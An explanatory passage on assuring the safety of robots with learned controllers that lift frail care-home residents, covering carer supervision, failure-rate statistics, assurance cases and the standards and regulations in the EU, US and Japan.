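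A robot looks much faster when it is compared with a floor lift. In *Time Efficiency and Ergonomic Assessment of a Robotic Wheelchair Transfer System*, eight able-bodied people helped with transfers using both a robotic system and a mechanical floor lift. Transfers took 144 seconds with the robot and 526 with the lift. Simple equipment can also save time. *The Use of the Self-Standing Turning Transfer Device to Perform Bed-To-Chair Transfers* tested a plain mechanical aid with 56 older hospital patients, more than in any of the robot studies above. The average transfer took 36 seconds with the aid and 48 by hand.

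A maker can make its robot look gentle by comparing it with lifting by hand, or quick by comparing it with a floor lift. The fairest comparison is with the best equipment a care home could buy instead. A study led by Vinstrup measured the physical load on 52 care workers through a full working day and found that it was lower with ceiling lifts and "intelligent" beds. A robot that only matches a ceiling lift on strain would need some other advantage, such as working in rooms without a ceiling track.

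### How much of this concerns a learned lift

None of this evidence shows AI controlling how a robot moves a person. Carers operate Hug with buttons, and *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* states that Resyone does not operate autonomously. ALTA's learned models help it recognise a scene, not carry a person in its arms. AIREC has learned to lift, but it has moved only a mannequin this way.

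Learned systems have come into contact with people in gentler tasks, such as the handovers described earlier, in which a robot arm took objects from people's palms. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots built on large general-purpose AI models. In one study, people told a feeding robot their preferences aloud. In another, a language model guided range-of-motion exercises, and people used more appropriate force when touching. The language model mostly interpreted requests or gave advice, while the robot's physical actions stayed within fixed limits.

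Results from even a large trial of a robot trained to feed or dress people would apply poorly to lifting the resident, because a robot holding someone up cannot simply let go when it is unsure. A feeding robot can stop or withdraw because a chair supports the person's weight. A dressing robot can often do the same, provided that the person is not leaning on it or tangled in a sleeve. Such trials could still show how people react to a robot's touch, and whether a controller trained on simulated bodies works on real ones.

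Qiu and colleagues also found that few studies systematically report how their robots fail, or how carers should intervene when the system is uncertain. Most of the robots in the review hold conversations, and a bad reply is usually easy to recover from. For a robot that lifts people, however, the failures are the most important results. A trial report should describe every slip, stop and rescue, including those that ended well.

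### Can a carer catch her?

Most proposals for early use put a trained carer beside the robot. Whether that protects the resident depends on how quickly things go wrong.

If she falls freely from 60 cm above the floor, she lands in 0.35 seconds. An attentive carer who needs one second to notice, decide and get both hands to her would be far too late. Even in the slower slip described earlier, on arms tilted by 20 degrees, she slides about 30 cm in that second, which could be the whole length of the forearm under her. The carer would then have to catch 50 kg, roughly three times the 16 kg lifting limit for healthcare workers, and would probably be injured as well.

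A carer can do much more about problems that develop over several seconds or start before the lift. These include a catheter bag still hooked to the bed, a wheelchair with its brakes off, a hand on the rail, and a resident who has gone pale. If the resident's trunk sags by one degree per second, the carer has time to order the robot to lower the resident. The safety layer should handle anything faster. If the carer has to hold down a button to keep the robot moving, releasing the button should trigger a fallback instead of a plain stop.

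People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and the better the robot works, the less reason carers have to watch. If the robot met its target of one drop in 100,000 transfers, a carer who supervised 20 transfers a shift for 220 shifts a year would see a drop about once in 23 years. Patients relax too. *Use of robot technology in passive mobilization* tested a robot that exercises the legs of acutely ill older people as they lie in bed. All 12 patients interviewed felt safe, and one said that after a few sessions she would be comfortable without the physiotherapist at her side the whole time. That confidence may be reasonable when a bed supports the patient, but it would be dangerous when a robot is lifting them.

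Staffing makes this worse. Care homes buy transfer robots largely so that one carer can do the work of two, as happened with Resyone. That carer has other residents waiting and nobody else in the room to help.

To measure carers' attention rather than assume it, a trainer could stage slow faults without warning during mannequin transfers on ordinary shifts, including at night. If carers respond correctly to 27 of 30 faults, the upper confidence bound on the share they miss is about 24%. The safety claim should then be based on carers catching no more than about three quarters of such faults, and none of the fast ones. Carers who know that drills happen may watch more closely, which would bias the result but also make residents safer.

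### Near misses and drift

Once the robot is in routine use, the home needs to record harm and near misses, in addition to any reports the law requires. In a project run by Yamanashi Prefecture in Japan, a care home introducing Hug and another lifting device planned to count near misses and accidents every month, along with hospital stays caused by falls during transfers. It also wrote a manual that covers when to stop using the devices and what to do if something goes wrong.

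Monthly counts in one home can reveal a disaster but not a modest increase in risk. If a home averages one fall a year during transfers, it will have two or more in about one year out of four by chance alone. To detect a doubling of the rate within a reasonable time, the maker has to combine records from many homes, including the number of transfers in each.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give an earlier warning, but only if everyone counts them the same way. The robot's log of interventions and margins helps, but carers have to add what the sensors miss, such as a hand they moved out of the way. Video would make it much easier to reconstruct a slip, but few residents would want a camera recording them in bed. Eide and Holt suggest thermal and depth sensors for a meal-delivery robot, with colour video only for authorised, time-limited diagnosis of faults. A lifting robot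 could keep a short depth recording of each transfer and delete it unless something went wrong.

Drift is a gradual change in the robot or its surroundings, such as padding that flattens or a force sensor that loses its calibration. It rarely shows in a single transfer but can show in the average of many. In the earlier example, the smallest force margin averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If worn padding lowers that average to 0.35, any single transfer will still look normal. But the average of 100 transfers has a standard error of about 0.01, so at 40 transfers a day the drop would be clear within three days. Engineers should make this comparison separately for each resident, because a new resident with a different build could shift the average without any fault in the robot.

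The robot can also check its force sensor by lifting a known weight every morning. A 10 kg test block should register about 98 newtons. If the reading is 90, someone should recalibrate the sensor before the robot lifts anybody, because the same 8% error would make a 300-newton load read about 24 newtons too low.

### Updates

Retraining the network voids the earlier evidence about how often it fails, but the maker may need to retrain it to fix a fault that monitoring has found. The maker can limit the risk by first running the new network alongside the old one. Both receive the same sensor readings and calculate commands, but only the old network's commands reach the motors. Engineers can then look for transfers in which their commands differ.

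Running a new network on sensor readings from transfers controlled by the old one catches gross errors without putting anyone at risk. It cannot show how a whole transfer would go, because once the new network gave a different command, all later readings would have changed. The new version must still repeat the mannequin tests and at least a short trial with volunteers before it lifts residents. If the maker changes only the padding, it can keep the results for the network's arithmetic but must repeat the pressure and friction measurements. Each transfer record should therefore include the versions of the network, the safety layer and the padding.

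### Care plans as runtime checks

Monitoring can also cover the care around the lift. In *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026) propose turning a clinical pathway, the plan for a patient's care over time, into rules that a robot checks as it works. The rules cover permitted ranges, timing, the order of actions, and links between events, such as a drop in blood pressure after a pill. Clinicians write the rules, and the robot cannot change them.

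The rules use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. For the resident, who may feel faint when she first sits up, a rule might be

$$\Box\left(\text{upright} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[1,3]}\;\text{BP} \ge 100\right)$$

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some point within this interval". Whenever the backrest brings her upright, her systolic blood pressure must be at least 100 at some point between one and three minutes later. These numbers are illustrative. The result is a margin, as with the handling limits. A single reading of 108 in that interval gives a margin of 8. A single reading of 92 gives a margin of −8, and the robot should not start the lift.

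Franchini and colleagues keep the size of a violation separate from the confidence that it is real. In their example, a blood-pressure reading of 152 against an upper limit of 140 counts as a clinical problem. When the cuff stops working partway through a later measurement, the monitor reports a device fault instead of a problem with the patient. A care home needs this distinction because staff soon ignore alarms set off by loose sensors.

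The design is still a concept. Its one-day record is invented, and it has not been tested on patients. The monitor may also have to wait three minutes to determine whether she has broken the rule above, which is too slow for the lift itself. The design is better suited to checks before and after the lift. For instance, a pathway could require a carer to confirm ten minutes after the transfer that she has not slid forward, and a nurse to look at her skin that evening.

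### Levels of earned autonomy

Eide and Holt's *ARC* includes Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA), a scheme that bases a robot's autonomy on its record in use. LEA is a draft for public comment and has no legal force. Each permission covers one robot doing one type of task at one site, so a good record in a care home would not qualify the same robot to work in a private house.

The levels run from A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, to A5, full autonomy, which no robot can yet qualify for. At A2 the robot does the task under supervision, and at A3 it works autonomously under set conditions. A minor injury or near miss automatically suspends the robot's permission, and any harm to a vulnerable person revokes it. These rules are admirably strict, but they give staff who depend on the robot a reason not to report near misses, so many of those would have to be identified from the robot's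 log.

In Eide and Holt's main example, a meal-delivery robot in a care home must meet several conditions to move from A2 to A3. It must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, use its fallbacks correctly at least 98% of the time, and have no unresolved injury or near miss. At 400 hours, the limit allows one intervention.

One intervention is weak evidence of such a low rate. If interventions occur independently at a steady rate, and $\mu$ is the expected number in 400 hours, the chance of seeing at most one is

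$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)$$

The probability of passing falls to 5% when $\mu$ is about 4.74, or nearly 1.2 interventions per 100 hours. A robot that passes could therefore need help almost five times as often as the threshold rate. A robot with twice the permitted rate passes 41% of the time, while one exactly at the limit fails 26% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.25 per 100 hours would take about 1,200 hours with no interventions, or 1,900 with one. Eide and Holt acknowledge that the proposed thresholds have not been validated empirically.

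The intervention rate also depends on the supervisor, which further weakens it as a measure of safety. A carer who stops watching intervenes less, which makes the robot look safer.

Hours are also a poor measure of how much a lifting robot has been tested. If the trial counts all of a ten-hour day in which the robot makes 40 transfers, 400 hours cover 1,600 transfers. If it counts only the time spent on transfers, at one minute each, 400 hours cover 24,000. A threshold for a lifting robot should be set as a number of transfers and a number of different residents.

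The resident's robot could not use this route to A3 anyway, because LEA caps physical assistance at A2, with live supervision, however good the record. Eide and Holt support the cap with a study of how older people perceive social robots, which is not evidence that a supervisor can prevent a fall. The cap is still wise because a carer can catch problems that develop slowly, but two other parts of LEA would need to change to make it suitable for lifts.

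Under the fallback procedure, the robot must secure what it is holding, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, notify someone and wait. If it is holding a resident, it must lower her onto a safe surface before it withdraws. LEA also limits robots that keep learning after release, to A3 if they learn on site and generally to A2 if they learn from a whole fleet. Neither limit further restricts a robot that the contact rule already limits to A2. As drafted, these limits would let a robot lift residents with a network that changes from week to week, as long as a carer was watching. A rule for lifting should require the network to stay unchanged between tested releases.

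## Building the assurance case and getting it certified

By this stage the maker has a proof about a few seconds of the carry, a safety layer, results from thousands of mannequin lifts and a log from every care home. None of these alone supports the claim that the robot drops a resident in at most 1 in 100,000 transfers. An assurance case combines them as evidence in a structured argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use. Assessors and regulators then decide whether to accept it, mostly under standards and laws written for simpler machines.

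### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

One claim in the assurance case for the resident's transfer is that she will not slide off the robot's forearms during the carry. The argument is that friction holds her as long as the arms tilt by less than 5 degrees, and that the safety layer keeps them below that. The evidence is the proof about the safety layer and friction measurements. The assumptions are that she pushes with no more than 100 newtons and that nobody has left a slide sheet under her. If a reviewer finds that the engineers measured friction on jeans instead of a nightdress, the friction step of the argument fails, and everyone can see which other claims depend on it.

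Engineers usually draw the assurance case as a tree. The main claim splits into supporting claims, which split further until a test or a proof can settle each one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found the important hazards | Hazard analyses, incident records, observation of carers | A hazard that builds up over months, or one that nobody measures |
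| The handling limits protect her | Pressure measurements, her own examination | No agreed limit for drag on fragile skin |
| The network rarely brings her close to a limit | Mannequin lifts, searches for failures, trials | Too few body types, or retraining |
| The safety layer gets her to a safe surface when it does | A proof about the layer, provoked slips on a mannequin | Slips that start faster than those in the tests |
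| Motors, brakes and sensors work when the layer needs them | Component failure rates, daily self-tests | One fault that disables several parts |
| The assumptions hold in the care home | Brake sensor, carer's checks, unannounced drills | Short-staffed nights |

The maximum drop rate also has to be divided among these claims. A simple version is

$$p_{\text{drop}} \le p_n m + p_h + p_a$$

where $p_n$ is the share of transfers in which the network brings her close to a limit, $m$ is the share of those events in which the safety layer fails to save her, $p_h$ is the chance of a drop from broken hardware, and $p_a$ is the chance of a drop because an assumption was false. Suppose $p_n$ is 1 in 100 and $m$ is 1 in 2,000, which together allow 5 drops per million transfers. If hardware adds 1 per million and false assumptions add 4, the total is 10 per million, exactly the claimed rate. The figure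 for assumptions could come from a carer who forgets the wheelchair's brakes once in 1,000 transfers and a sensor that misses this once in 250.

That last multiplication is valid only if the two mistakes are unrelated. If the sensor breaks on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, it misses every forgotten brake in between.

Combining claims lowers confidence. If the engineers know each of the four numbers with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is too optimistic could be as high as 20%. To have 95% confidence in the whole claim, they can require 98.75% confidence in each number. For $m$, that raises the number of provoked slips the robot must get through without a failure from about 6,000 to about 8,800.

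A well-organized assurance case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had failed to deal with the fire hazard. The official inquiry found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so preparing the case became a paperwork exercise. A maker that has spent years on a robot is likely to make the same assumption, so it should pay an outside reviewer to look for reasons why the case fails, and publish any that the reviewer could not resolve.

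### Where the network enters the case

In 2021, engineers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of the assurance case that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages produces a piece of the argument.

| Stage | What the maker would have to show for the transfer |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which safety requirements depend on the network. For example, it may bring her close to a limit in at most 1 in 100 transfers |
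| Requirements for the model | The same requirements as measurable properties of the network, such as a command that changes by at most 1 cm when her estimated position is wrong by 2 cm |
| Data | That the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Learning | Why this kind of network and this way of training it suit the task |
| Verification | That the finished network meets its requirements on cases it has not trained on |
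| Deployment | That it still meets them on the physical robot, and that the robot notices when conditions leave the operating envelope |

The engineers wrote AMLAS for supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A controller like AIREC's has no such set, because it generates its own experience in the simulator. The closest equivalent to a data audit is an audit of the simulator and the reward. AIREC would fail that audit for this resident even before testing, because its simulated bodies were too light and its reward ignored force. Researchers at York have since adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything. The vehicle doesn't hold a person, but the adapted assurance argument at least covers the simulator and the reward.

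AMLAS does not specify a number of trials or a tolerable failure rate. Two makers could follow all six stages and produce very different amounts of evidence, so an assessor still has to judge how much is enough.

### Standards that almost fit

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out for this robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots: mobile servants, physical assistants such as exoskeletons, and machines that people ride | Medical devices |
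| ISO 10535:2021 | Hoists for moving disabled people, and the slings or seats that hold them | Arms that choose their own path and grip |
| IEC 80601-2-78:2019 | Medical robots that help patients with impaired movement, for example in rehabilitation | Any specific method for judging a learned lift |
| ISO 13849-1 | The reliability of the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions | Whether the rest of the control system makes good decisions |

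ISO 13482 may not apply to a robot that transfers people. A revision will replace the 2014 edition and widen its scope from personal care robots to service robots in general. In mid-2026 the revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval, and it is not intended for medical applications. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), excludes robots that are medical devices and, according to its scope, has no requirements for transporting people with service robots. If the final text keeps that wording, the standard will not cover a transfer robot that is a medical device. It may cover other transfer robots, but without any requirements for their main job.

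Parts of the draft would still be useful. It has clauses on physical contact, autonomous decisions, stability while carrying loads, and moving a robot in an emergency. Another clause covers joint injuries caused by pushing a limb beyond its range of motion, which is one of the main hazards to the resident. That clause is in the chapter on wearable robots, but a maker could apply it voluntarily.

ISO 10535 is closer to the task for frame strength, base stability and lowering someone after a fault. It is less clear that the rehabilitation standard applies. Carrying a woman who cannot stand arguably compensates for her lost movement, but the typical machine under that standard guides a leg or an arm while something else supports the patient.

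An assessor might reasonably ask for all four, plus separate evidence about the network. None of them sets contact limits for frail people being carried, so the maker would have to justify its own limits.

### Why a reliable safety circuit is not enough

ISO 13849 assigns each safety function, such as cutting motor power when a force is too high, a performance level from a to e. The level depends partly on how often the parts that carry out the function would fail dangerously.

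| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 1 year |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | About 11 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | About 38 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | About 114 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | About 1,140 years |

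The required level depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. A fall could kill the resident, she is exposed for the whole lift, and she cannot avoid it, so the required level is e, the strictest.

Even level d appears much stricter than the example claim. At its worst permitted rate, the circuit would fail dangerously in about 1 in 60 million one-minute transfers, provided that a self-test before each lift catches any fault that has arisen since the last one. Now suppose the network opens the robot's arms slightly too far in 1 transfer out of 1,000, slowly and with little force. The resident falls, even though the circuit has worked as designed, because the force never exceeded the limit. Drops caused by the network would outnumber dangerous circuit failures by 60,000 to one, yet the maker could truthfully advertise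 a level d safety system.

The maker cannot simply calculate a performance level for the network as well. The calculation is based on how often relays, sensors and processors break, and takes into account duplicate parts and self-tests that find faults. The network's arithmetic doesn't wear out, but if certain readings lead to a wrong command, they will do so every time. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often a care home produces those readings. Duplicating the network doesn't help, since both copies would make the same mistake.

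*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots run by large general-purpose models need notions of safety that go beyond physical constraints. This is also true of a robot that lifts people, because it could carry the wrong patient, such as a woman in the next bed with a new hip fracture, without exceeding any force or speed limit. A circuit can prevent this only if it has a way to check who is in the bed.

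The solution is to extend what the safety functions measure, as with the slip sensors and tilt limits described earlier, and to assess each function separately. A performance level is then good evidence for $p_h$ in the formula above, but it provides no information about $p_n$ and only part of what the maker needs to know about $m$.

### The transfer bed that passed

Panasonic obtained certification with a design that avoids lifting the user. In 2009 it showed Roboticbed, a bed that turned into a powered wheelchair so that its user could get up without a carer. Its successor, the splitting bed Resyone, is simpler and needs a carer to operate it. In 2014, the year ISO 13482 came out, the Japan Quality Assurance Organization certified Resyone under the standard, making it one of the first products to pass.

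Certification under ISO 13482 depends on the maker's risk assessment and on checks that each protective measure works. For a bed that splits to form a chair, an assessor checks whether the two halves lock together when they should, whether a hand can get caught as the backrest rises, whether the chair will tip on a sloping floor, and whether the movement stops when the carer lets go of the control. The assessor can settle each of these using drawings and a few hundred repeated tests under load.

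The control was easier to certify for several reasons that do not apply to a pair of robot arms. Each motor moves one part along one path, so the assessor can try every position. The resident lies on the same surface throughout, so the machine never has to compute how to hold her. A carer starts each movement. Stopping is nearly always safe because a stopped bed still supports the resident. None of the machine's behaviour is learned, so later production units respond in the same way as the certified one.

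A maker can copy this approach for a robot that carries trays by keeping the network out of every safety function and certifying only the rest. The approach does not work for a robot that lifts people, because the network's ordinary job is to keep hold of the resident, and an assessor must treat that as a safety function. Certification also did not remove every hazard from the bed, since staff in the study described earlier still saw their resident slide forward in the seat.

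### European law

In the European Union, whether a robot is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends. The Medical Device Regulation covers products meant to alleviate or compensate for a disability, among other purposes, and makers already sell hoists under it. Eide and Holt think that wheelchair transfer robots probably fall under it too, with ISO 10535 as the relevant product standard. A maker can't avoid the rules just by calling its robot a household helper, because regulators also look at the instructions and the advertising.

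Hoists are in class I, the lowest risk class, where makers normally declare conformity without an outside assessor. Software that drives a device takes the same class as the device. So if regulators treat a carrying robot as a kind of hoist, its neural network could reach the market on the maker's own declaration.

The AI Act does not close this gap. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and will take full effect in 2028, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law already requires a third-party assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that makers need not choose such an assessment merely because a product contains high-risk AI. A class I robot would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, however dangerous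 its network. This looks like the most serious gap in the European rules for patient handling, and regulators could close it by moving robots that carry people into a higher class.

If the robot is not a medical device, the main law is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires third-party assessment for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for machines with such systems built in. A medical robot that is also a machine has to meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones.

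Whether that covers the resident's robot depends on whether its network is self-evolving and whether the network performs a safety function. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a maker could argue that the term excludes a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The maker could also argue that the network performs no safety function if it only moves the arms and a conventional safety layer enforces the limits.

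The Omnibus takes a broader view of the second question under the AI Act. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people. AI that only provides automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that could cause the robot to drop someone clearly counts. However, the robot falls under the high-risk rules only if the third-party condition is also met, which depends on the two questions about the Machinery Regulation.

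The Omnibus also removed machinery from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which still apply to medical devices. The European Commission has to write equivalent requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, make parts of the AI Act unnecessary |
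| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses of AI, including emotion recognition |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing assessment bodies for medical devices and other products to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products. The new AI requirements for machinery must also apply by this date |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were on the market earlier |

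The AI Act's entry on emotion recognition could unexpectedly cover a care robot. A monitor that infers fear from the resident's face may count as emotion recognition, while one that detects pain does not, because the Act treats pain as a physical state.

The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without its AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call this a limbo. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A care home would face the same problem if a robot dropped a resident. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, is less worried in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It notes that the general health and safety requirements apply throughout and that makers may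 use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but it accepts that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. As Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard cannot create a duty that the law leaves out.

Under the AI Act, a maker that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before 2 August 2028 may go on selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Retraining the network could well count as a significant change, which gives the maker a reason to leave a known fault unfixed. The 2030 deadline limits this exemption for robots intended for public authorities, which may include some council-run care homes.

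Under the Machinery Regulation, a care home or contractor can take on the maker's legal duties if it retrains a robot's network in a way the maker did not plan and this creates a new hazard.

### The United States and Japan

The FDA classifies mains-powered patient lifts as class II, a middle category, but exempts them from its usual review before sale. The exemption doesn't cover products that use a fundamentally different technology from lifts already on the market, and a robot with two arms and a learned controller almost certainly does. The maker would have to show that the robot is substantially equivalent to an existing device or, more plausibly, ask the FDA to create a new category through the De Novo route. That request needs evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the FDA can attach special requirements to the new category. The agency already has experience with assurance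 cases, which it has recommended for infusion pumps since 2014.

Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the planned changes, the tests each must pass and the risks each could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new application.

For the resident's robot, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the network on more body shapes between 45 and 55 kg. This would reduce paperwork, but each new version would still have to pass the same tests as any retrained network, with no result worse than a fixed limit, and staff would need a way to restore the old version. Extending the range to 90 kg would be a poor candidate for such a plan because it changes the motors' loads, the fallback and the people at risk all at once. The plan also would not cover a network that keeps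 changing by itself in ways the maker cannot describe beforehand.

Japan likewise separates medical devices from welfare equipment by intended purpose. Cyberdyne has used both routes for its powered exoskeleton, HAL. One version obtained ISO 13482 certification for support in daily life, and another won approval in 2015 as a medical device for treating certain nerve and muscle diseases. A transfer robot sold to help carers could probably take the welfare route, as transfer beds have. The maker would then avoid a medical-device review, but a care home would have to rely more on voluntary certification.

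In 2020, Japan introduced a system of pre-approved changes for medical devices, called IDATEN. As in the United States, the maker first gets a plan for improvements confirmed and can then carry them out with less delay. A robot sold as welfare equipment has no medical approval to amend, so IDATEN would not apply to it, and a regulator might not see the retrained network before the robot used it to lift someone.

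### Approving one action at a time

All these systems approve a product for a purpose. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose authorising particular physical actions, within existing law, according to whether people could recover from a failure. Competence is necessary but not sufficient. They also ask whether the failure would be detected, whether it could be interrupted, whether the harm could be reversed or treated, and whether the consequences are bounded. If an action fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict it, redesign it or refuse permission. Their example is a robot that repositions patients.

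The criteria give very different answers at two points in the resident's transfer.

| Criterion | Raised 5 cm above the mattress | Halfway through the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Slip sensors, and the carer can see her | Slip sensors, though the arms may hide her from the carer |
| Interruption | The robot can lower her in about a second | It needs several seconds to reach the bed or the chair |
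| Reversal or treatment | She is back on the bed, perhaps with a bruise | A broken hip may never fully heal |
| Bounded consequences | A drop of 5 cm onto a soft surface | A drop of 60 cm or more onto the floor |

Liu and Liu present this as a concept that still needs testing, and one criterion is too generous. Surgeons can treat a broken hip, but a frail 85-year-old may not walk or live as she did before, so "treatable" should mean that she is likely to regain what she lost. The scheme is still more useful to a care home than a single verdict on the whole robot. A home could let the robot raise a resident 5 cm while a carer slides a sling underneath her, then use a hoist to carry her. This would spare the carer some of the worst bending.
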